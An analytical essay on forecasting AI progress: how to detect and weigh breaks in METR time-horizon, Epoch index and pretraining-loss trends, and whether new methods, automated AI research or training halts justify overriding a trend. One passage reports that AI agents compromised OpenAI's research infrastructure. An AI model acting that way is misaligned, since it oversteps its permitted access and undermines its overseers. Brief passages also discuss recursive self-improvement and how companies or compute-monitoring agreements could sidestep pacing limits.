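A parole table produces thousands of forecasts, each with its own outcome. A trend model of the best AI system's abilities makes essentially one forecast, that the trend will continue, and each new system partly tests it. These tests are not independent, because a company builds each system partly from the data and methods behind its last one. If one system scores above the trend line, the next probably will too. Many series also include only record-setting systems, so no point can fall below the one before it.

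Meehl's proposal to score a clinician's overrides doesn't work here either. A clinician might disagree with a formula 20 times in a few years, but a forecaster who follows a single trend might announce only twice in a decade that it has changed. Being right both times would prove little, since coin tosses would do as well one time in four. The forecaster could add claims about other trends, such as the price of solar panels, but would have to argue that those trends belong in the same reference class as AI.

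### Adding a bend to the line

A trend model does have one advantage, which is that it is easy to write down what a break would look like. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. With time t in months and logarithms to base 2, the line is

log₂(quantity) = a + b × t

The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so a quantity that doubles every 7 months has a slope of 1/7, or 0.143. To allow for a new slope after a date T, the analyst adds one term:

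log₂(quantity) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The new term is zero until T and then grows steadily, so the slope is b before T and b + c afterwards. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, c is 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.107. A sudden jump needs a different term, a constant that applies from T on. It raises all later forecasts by the same factor, while the effect of a new slope keeps growing.

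Dawes and colleagues recommended the same method in 1993 for ordinary prediction equations. Analysts can revise an equation as new outcomes come in, so they thought critics were making a simple error in calling statistical rules too rigid for a changing world.

An analyst can test for a changed trend by adding a variable that is 0 for cases before the suspected date and 1 for cases after it, and multiplying it by each of the equation's other inputs. Suppose a parole formula adds 5 percentage points of risk for every earlier conviction. If the product of earlier convictions and the before-and-after variable gets a weight of 3, each conviction has added 8 points since that date. In a trend model, the input is time, and the weight on the product, c, is the change in slope. The analyst then checks whether the product terms improve the fit by more than chance would explain. Economists usually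 trace this kind of test to a 1960 paper by Gregory Chow.

Dawes and colleagues also suggest that analysts state in advance when and how they expect the equation to change, then revise that belief as data arrive. They accept that this takes judgment. Unlike an override, this judgment applies to the whole set of predictions, so every later case tests it. They advise making such changes cautiously. In a trend model, that could mean moving the slope halfway from the old value to the new one. Halfway between the slopes for doubling times of 7 and 4 months is a doubling time of about 5 months.

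The test is much weaker if the analyst chooses the date after looking at the data. A standard test of one date fixed beforehand gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If someone tried 20 dates and the tests were independent, at least one would give a false alarm 64% of the time. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. One participant in the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that an analyst can always use an extra parameter to fit the last point perfectly. As with any other rule, the analyst can address this by testing the bent line on new points.

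### What economists learned about breaks

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relations estimated under one government policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, if unemployment has tended to fall when inflation rises, a government might try to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relation no longer holds. Economic forecasters who know that a policy is changing therefore have a reason to expect a break in the trend before it appears in the data.

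The distinction between a changed trend and an exceptional case applies to a recent proposal about AI. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's objection in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of the next stage, reinforcement learning. If they did, the past relation between loss and ability would be a poor guide to what a model at the limit could do.

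The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry attributed much of forecast failure to sudden shifts in the average level of a series. A common remedy is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast. If last month's sales were 30 units above the forecast, the forecaster adds 30 to this month's forecast.

This correction reduces the average squared error only if the lasting shift is larger than the model's typical random error. Let σ be the typical size of the random error and δ the size of the shift. Without the correction, the average squared error is δ² + σ². The correction removes the shift but adds last month's random error to the new forecast, so the average becomes 2σ². If there has been no shift, the correction doubles the average squared error. This may partly explain why the supply-chain planners in the studies by Fildes and colleagues did better with large adjustments than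 with small ones.

Correcting a trend's level does not correct its slope. If the slope has changed, a forecaster who resets the trend to the latest value every month but keeps the old slope will make good forecasts for next month but poor ones for two years ahead.

### The cost of reacting late and of false alarms

A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold in two years, and one that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold. If the doubling time has just fallen from 7 months to 4, a forecaster who keeps using the old rate will be too low by a factor of about 6 after two years. Switching to the faster rate when the trend hasn't changed would make the forecast too high by the same factor.

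The difference is hard to see at first:

| Time since the break | Quantity compared with the old line |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 2.4 times |
| 24 months | 5.9 times |

Suppose measurements typically differ from the trend line by a factor of 1.5, and a new measurement six months after a suspected break falls exactly on the steeper line. If the scatter follows a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, the likelihood ratio for a break is only about 1.8, which raises a forecaster's initial 10% belief in the break to 17%. If four measurements spread over the first year all fall on the steeper line, the combined ratio is about 93, which raises the 10% to 91%. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the forecaster named the date of the break beforehand, so real evidence is weaker.

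Waiting a year is often reasonable, because the forecaster can then switch to the new slope and be right from then on. But waiting can harm decisions that somebody has to make in the meantime, such as how large a power station to build. For those decisions, how confident the forecaster must be in the new slope before adopting it depends on which error is worse, as it does for a parole board. If a forecast that is too low does three times as much harm as one that is too high by the same factor, the forecaster should adopt the steeper slope as soon as its probability passes 25%.

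### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a well-known trend in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time, with length measured by how long people needed to do the task.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about one of METR's updates, gives the first three figures in the table. The last figure comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which describes the plot that METR replaced in November 2026.

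| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Possible speed-up in 2024, noted in the original report | 3–5 months | 5- to 16-fold |
| Later update, models from 2024 and 2025 | about 3.5 months | about 11-fold |
| Plot in use until November 2026 | 4 months | 8-fold |

METR found the change in trend by fitting separate lines to recent models. The speed-up was partly visible in its original report, but METR could only call it a possibility because the estimate relied on six points. The later update supported it with data from new models, which is stronger evidence than a better fit to the old ones.

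How much the trend changed is less certain than whether it changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in METR's series at 40%, starting in October 2024. A 40% faster pace would shorten a doubling time of 7 months to 5, while METR's own update halved it to 3.5. Over two years, doubling every 5 months gives 28-fold growth, and doubling every 3.5 months gives 116-fold.

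Measurement error is a rival explanation, since METR has to estimate how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length could create or hide a bend. ErnestScribbler says the published data cannot rule out one such error, since METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true trend would be even steeper.

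A temporary speed-up would produce the same data points so far as a lasting one. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the faster growth may come from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that if this ends soon, the long-run trend will have moved forward by less than a year. While the doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 7, each month adds an extra month of progress at the old rate. If the fast period lasts a year and the old rate then returns, total growth over two years is about 35-fold, which is about three times what the old trend predicts and less than a third of what a lasting change would bring.

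One public forecast looked too low within weeks because it reacted cautiously to a possible change in trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the best AI time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end. Because recent doubling times might be shorter, she raised her estimate to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March she expected more than 100 hours by December.

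Her original figure assumed a doubling time of a little under 6 months. Doubling every 4 months would have given about 48 hours, above the range she thought likely. She had moved in the right direction, but only a small part of the way towards the recent trend. Still, the February model alone was weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 hours, hardly above the previous model's score, to 66 hours.

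The interval was so wide because the model could do most of METR's tasks. Of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, which left few that could separate it from a better model. The newest points matter most to anyone looking for a break in the series, but METR measures them least precisely.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, addresses this with much longer tasks and adds more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, models remain weaker where a task calls for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A slope fitted to coding tasks with checkable answers may therefore not apply to this kind of work, regardless of how the slope has changed recently.

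### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests more carefully for a break in the trend. It fits eight kinds of curve to the index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics measure and a measure built from WeirdML, an unusual set of coding problems. The curves include a single straight line, a line with one bend and several that steepen continuously. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the procedure. An extra parameter that only fits noise would not improve these predictions.

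Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor overall was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models' line starts with a jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the other line. Several other steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not determine a precise growth rate. The results held for different ways of choosing the data points, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

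WeirdML showed no break in its trend, and Epoch AI offers two reasons. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They also cover many of the same models and similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated series.

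The slope before the break is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 in March 2022, with a plausible range from 104 to 122. The best model two years later scores 127.3, a gain of about half the width of that range. Any error in the early slope changes the estimated acceleration.

Another possibility is that the index as a whole never had a single break. It records the best model from any company, so it follows whichever company leads. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous author separates the companies and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show nothing similar that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up once, Anthropic later than OpenAI and perhaps for the same reason. Someone who instead sees two accelerations of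 the whole field might expect a third.

The evidence on Anthropic's change is thin. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the company's index scores and found that a jump at one new family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the points quite well. Only a handful of models help distinguish a large change of slope from a jump with a smaller change, but the forecasts from the two diverge further each year.

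Hardly anyone expected the 2024 break. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend began when people were saying pretraining was hitting a wall. The estimated date is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Either something other than reasoning models started the acceleration, or the data are too sparse to date it within a few months. Epoch AI's estimate of the date uses results up to December 2025, 20 months after the estimated break.

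Its cross-validation shows that a separate line for reasoning models became useful quickly once a few such models existed. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the break, because a forecaster in the spring of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to.

### Pretraining loss

The newest and sharpest change is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

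*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

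In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other reasonable fits give a speedup of four to ten times.

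A ratio like this depends heavily on the slower slope. If the loss had been falling by 0.04 a year before 2026, the same recent slope would be only about four times as steep. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and gives one reason to doubt this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when a model has not become worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the curve leaves out some real progress before 2026 and the bend looks sharper than it was, although a change of tokens in 2024 cannot explain the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's whole shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it, and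 OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, is a partial check. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test texts, so their curves are comparable in shape but not in level.

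A forecaster who accepts that the change is real still has to decide whether it will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. On this account, the flat and steep stretches are parts of one trend. METR's two slopes average a fall of about 0.05 a year over the four years to November 2026, and this average might predict the future better than either slope alone.

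OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model line would reach 0.70 in under five months at the recent slope, about 14 months at the four-year average, and nearly three years at the old slope. A few more models should show which slope is closest, because a catch-up has to end once the delayed work is done.

People inside OpenAI could have seen this break as it happened, but outsiders got the data nine months after the estimated date. Outsiders did have a clue from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who, as gw notes, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. His remark was a reason to expect an unusually good model, but it was not evidence of whether later models would keep improving at the same pace.

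Techkoll reports that neither of the broader measures, Epoch AI's index and METR's own capability index, bends in early 2026 as loss does. The reverse happened in 2024, when the index rose faster while OpenAI's loss barely moved. Lorica compares two OpenAI models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which would let test scores and loss change separately.

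A break in one series is therefore weak evidence of a break in another. Forecasters have good reason to abandon the 2022–2025 slope for pretraining loss, but before doing the same for the capabilities index, they would have to show that lower loss now raises the index by a predictable amount. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss.

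## Whether new AI training methods or architectures justify overriding a trend

A forecaster who waits for a change in trend to show up in the data will notice it late. Outsiders learned about the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss nine months after it began. People who follow AI research closely often hear of a new training method before it has affected the data, and some argue that the forecast should change immediately.

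To justify overriding an AI trend as a broken-leg case, a forecaster has to name a development that the trend model omits and estimate how much it will change the growth rate and from what date. The forecaster also needs good reasons for those estimates before any change appears in the data. "The labs have something big coming" meets none of these requirements. Pointing to a bend that has already appeared isn't a broken-leg argument, because anyone can refit the trend line to it.

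### Why the trend may already include the next new method

The long trends in AI come from a succession of methods. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the length of task that models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. During those years, companies moved from models that only continued a text to models tuned on people's ratings of their answers, and then to models that reason before they answer. The trend line already includes the effects of these changes. A forecaster who predicts faster progress than the line because of another new method may be counting the same thing twice, like an admissions committee that adjusts a formula's prediction because a teacher's letter mentions poor grades, when the formula already includes those grades.

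New methods are also too common to be strong evidence that a trend will change. Suppose companies announce a promising one in every year that precedes a rise in the growth rate, and in 90% of other years. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so an announcement would raise a 10% probability of a rise to 11%.

Insiders' promises have the same weakness. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps. The company's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, so his optimism was justified. But AI companies have commercial reasons to promise leaps whether or not they are coming, and outsiders can't easily tell which promises are based on results.

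Individual changes in model design may also contribute less than their reputation suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's best public design and each year's best public data from 2019 to 2025. Six years of better designs cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 3.7, while better data cut it by a factor of 12. The design gains averaged about 24% a year, spread over many separate changes. However, Patel and Han think new designs mattered mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which their experiment with small models could not measure.

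Even someone who has found an unusually important method must estimate its effect, usually from small experiments, and many methods work better at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example using mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. In the example, the design saves 10% at a small scale but makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. A forecaster who saw only the small experiment would greatly underestimate the method. Forecasters can also overestimate a method, because some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones.

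### Why a short series can mislead

METR's six-year series starts in 2019, two years after researchers at Google introduced the transformer. Every model in it is a transformer, so the series can't show what happens when a different architecture takes over. If changes that large arrive independently about once a decade, a six-year series has a 55% chance of containing none. The sociologist had the same problem, because none of his 750 people had a broken leg.

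The trend already includes the effects of typical new methods, so the fact that new methods always come along doesn't settle whether the next one's effect will be typical. A development can also change the process behind the trend, as Lucas argued about economic policy. Past growth rates are then a poor guide, however many years they cover.

Physicists made a justified early forecast when they built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942. They built it by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Every chain reaction died out until each neutron produced more than one new neutron on average, and then the reaction sustained itself. Enrico Fermi's team predicted almost exactly which layer would bring this about, because they had a tested theory and knew what to measure along the way. Anyone who extrapolated the reactor's power output from the earlier layers, without the theory,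 would have missed the change.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the Chicago reactor as an example in a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. They were discussing a 2018 essay in which Christiano argued that powerful AI would transform the world gradually. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

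Christiano's main reason was that people try hard to make AI useful. When many people are working to improve something, a slightly worse version usually comes first and has a slightly smaller effect. He thought the leap from chimpanzees to humans was a poor precedent, because evolution did not select either species for the kind of usefulness that engineers want from AI.

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse version usually exists but denied that its effects must be only slightly smaller. For example, an hour before the Chicago reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost able to do so but produced hardly any power. He also cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. He thought it broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology compared with earlier programs. He also thought human evolution suggested that a small change in design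 can bring many new abilities at once.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each relied on a theory of how technical improvements become abilities, and neither theory has passed the kind of tests that Fermi's had. They did give different probabilities that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's was 8% and Yudkowsky's at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 2, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance. Both expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred.

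### The candidates

The table shows how seven developments compare with Meehl's four features. The assessments are based on what people knew in 2017 for the transformer, what they knew in late 2024 for reasoning models, and what is known in December 2026 for the others.

| Candidate | Objective fact | Near-certain effect | Effect independent of other conditions | No doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
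| Transformer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reasoning models | Yes | Likely for checkable answers | No | Partly |
| Successor to the transformer or to language models | No | No | No | No |
| AI systems doing AI research | Partly | No | No | No |
| Shortage of data | No | No | No | Partly |
| Shortage of chips | Yes | Direction only | No | Mostly |
| Binding halt to training | Yes, once in force | Yes, for what it covers | Mostly | Yes |

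The transformer was probably the most important change of architecture in the history of language models, but it would not have qualified as a broken leg in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced it, reported a better score on a standard English–German translation test than any earlier system, and anyone could check that result. That score was no reason to expect the same design to write software nine years later, which also depended heavily on vast amounts of text and computing power. A forecaster who predicted all this in 2017 would have been right, but would have had no stronger evidence than the many people who expected great things from designs that achieved little.

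A proposed successor to language models is an even weaker reason to override the trend. The Decoder reports that a growing number of AI researchers consider today's language models a dead end and want new architectures. If language models stall, the trend will slow, but if something better replaces them, it may speed up. Nobody can check either forecast the way they can check an X-ray for a broken leg. The "dead end" forecast also has a poor record, since people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall at about the time the capability trend steepened in 2024.

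A successor to the transformer would become a stronger candidate for a broken-leg case if a company trained it at several sizes and published results showing that its advantage held or grew with each increase in compute. Those results would be an objective fact, and forecasters would need less theory to justify overriding the trend. They would still need to estimate how soon other companies could adopt the design and whether it worked with those companies' existing reinforcement learning methods.

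### Reasoning models

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts a problem many times, a computer marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In December 2024, three months after releasing o1-preview, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and about 70% of a standard set of software repair problems.

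Forecasters at the time disagreed about what these results meant. One view was that they would persuade investors to fund training systems costing about $150 billion, and that larger models would then sustain progress. A more sceptical view was that pretraining no longer produced much improvement and the new method was the only promising route left, so general progress depended on whether companies could extend it to problems whose answers a computer can't check. In March 2025, METR cautiously kept seven months as its main estimate of the doubling time.

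The steeper slopes that METR and Epoch AI later measured mostly supported people who had raised their forecasts for mathematics and programming. The evidence in late 2024 was objective, because the models existed and had published scores. It was also plausible to expect more progress on problems with checkable answers, since a company can generate as many as it likes and train the model on them. But the effect of this training depended on the starting model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI built its first reasoning models on GPT-4o. The same reinforcement learning would presumably have achieved less with a weaker model.

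The date of the effect was harder to predict than its direction. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's models sped up later than OpenAI's, anyone who applied the faster rate to Anthropic's models as soon as o1-preview came out would have been about a year early. Switching from a doubling time of 7 months to one of 3.5 months a year too early makes a forecast too high by a factor of 3.3.

It is still unclear exactly what caused the change. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months of each other, companies began using more reinforcement learning, letting models spend more computing power on each answer, and training them to write out their reasoning. A forecaster who had predicted the change because of any one of these could claim success. Records of such forecasts should therefore include the predicted cause as well as the predicted change, because a correct forecast made for the wrong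 reason is a poor guide to the next method.

In late 2024, a careful forecaster could reasonably have raised the probability of a faster trend in mathematics and programming from, say, 10% to 30%. The evidence was much better than a hunch, though far less conclusive than the hip cast in the original broken-leg example.

### AI systems doing AI research

The most disputed candidate for a broken-leg case is AI that speeds up AI development. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day of human work.

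OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

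One more training method usually causes a jump, a new slope or both, and the trend is then steady again. A feedback loop keeps changing the slope, because each improvement in AI also changes how quickly the next one arrives. Its effect depends on whether research speeds up faster than the remaining problems get harder:

next doubling time = last doubling time × (increase in work needed ÷ increase in research speed)

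Suppose AI ability now doubles in 4 months, and each doubling makes research 30% faster. The result depends greatly on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before:

| Extra work for each new doubling | Growth in two years |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 210-fold |
| 30% | 64-fold |
| 40% | about 35-fold |

In the first row, each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last. The doublings would become infinitely fast after 52 months, so the pattern must end before then. In the second row, the feedback exactly offsets the growing difficulty and the trend stays straight, so a straight trend doesn't prove that AI is contributing little to research. In the third row, progress slows down even though AI makes researchers faster every year.

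These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones precisely. The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

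Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster algorithms must improve for AI progress to double in speed. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still does, algorithms must contribute three for the total to double. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computing power, they must improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes a range of two to three times.

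Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of researchers' labour multiplied by the square root of the computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because researchers make the easiest improvements first, she thinks sustaining the faster pace now requires about ten times as much effective labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

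Researchers would be exactly ten times as fast if AI did 90% of their former work instantly and they did the remaining 10% at their old speed. Judging by OpenAI's figures, its agents are not close to this. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up only a tiny share of what they wrote. Anthropic's agents may be better, and researchers may drop the kinds of work that agents do badly. Still, a claimed tenfold speedup needs better support than staff members' impressions of their own productivity.

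Nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's acceleration to scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning. On this account, OpenAI accelerated for the same reason in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. If this is right, Anthropic's new slope should stay roughly constant. Cotra's account allows it to keep getting steeper, so another year of results would help to distinguish the two accounts.

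METR had evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders can't evaluate it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Even METR thinks other factors probably played the larger part in late 2025, so the claim that AI started the bend is weaker than the claim that AI is sustaining it now.

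Forecasters who accept the feedback explanation often expect the feedback to strengthen quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR saw no clear bottleneck, and that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people, less than a year away. OpenAI is more cautious about the pace. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main obstacles, and says computing power may also become a tighter limit.

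Davidson considers another reason that past gains might exaggerate how strong a feedback loop can be. Part of the benefit of some algorithms comes from growth in computing power, and a loop that improved algorithms much faster than companies could install chips would lose that part. He thinks the exaggeration is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms' gains every few months, and computing power changes little in that time.

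Automated research is the strongest current candidate for changing the process behind the trend, but its effect is also the hardest to quantify. A forecaster should give substantial weight to the possibility that the trend will steepen. But a confident date for runaway progress relies on a theory whose key quantity, the balance between faster research and harder problems, is still unknown.

### Shortages and halts

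People usually look for broken legs in AI that would raise a forecast, but a shortage of training data is a possible one that would lower it. Patel and Han's results imply that such a shortage could matter a great deal, since better data contributed more than three times as much as better designs in their small models. However, they suspect that large models depend less on carefully chosen data than small ones do. Companies now supplement human text with text written by AI. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, and they say they have no active reason to expect a stall. The supply of text on the internet is a real limit, but that alone doesn't show when, or whether, it will slow the trend.

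A chip shortage is easier to verify, because one can count chips. It would almost certainly make progress slower than it would be with plentiful chips, but by an uncertain amount. In Cotra's model, the rate of algorithmic discovery scales with the square root of the computing power for experiments, so halving that power would reduce the rate by about 29%. Kaplan writes that computing power is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. Past trends already include the effects of shortages, so only an unusually severe one would be new information.

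A binding halt to training comes closest to Meehl's example. A model that nobody trains cannot set a new record, much as a person in a hip cast cannot go to the cinema. We can predict this without a theory of intelligence. The hard part is establishing that a halt exists, applies to everyone and covers every way of making models more capable.

Restricting one kind of training can shift the work to other models. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted work on a model called Astra because of possible hacking abilities. During the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of that reduction, so total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly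 changed.

Companies could also technically comply with a limit without slowing down much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a temporary ban on training models with lower pretraining loss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They support the idea but prefer other limits, partly because a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear to comply with the limit. A ceiling on training compute has a different weakness. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that international agreements relying on monitoring large computer clusters may not work if companies can train leading models with relatively little compute.

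A general halt is still only a proposal. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A forecaster has to estimate the chance that such a law passes and that companies obey it, just as Meehl's observer would have to judge how likely a rumour about a cast is to be true. If the chance for the law is 10%, it should get a tenth of the weight today that it would get on the day it takes effect, when it would dominate the forecast.

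### The same method can break one forecast and leave another intact

Some trend models of AI extend test scores over time, regardless of what causes the improvement. Others predict a model's ability from the computing power used to train it, or from its pretraining loss. A new method can make the second kind of forecast inaccurate without affecting the first.

Suppose that every year companies double their training compute and make each operation four times as effective. A forecast that extrapolates progress over time predicts an eightfold gain in the combined total. If next year's fourfold efficiency gain comes from a completely new method, this forecast is still exactly right, while a forecast based only on compute predicts a twofold gain and is too low by a factor of four. The time-based forecast is wrong only if the new method's contribution differs from the usual fourfold gain.

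Reinforcement learning broke the relation between pretraining loss and ability in three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but the trend in ability hardly changed. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Anyone who forecast the index from loss would have expected almost no progress. Over the eight months between the first and last release, the index rose by 15 points a year, close to the 13.6 points a year of a line that Anthropic later fitted to its best models.

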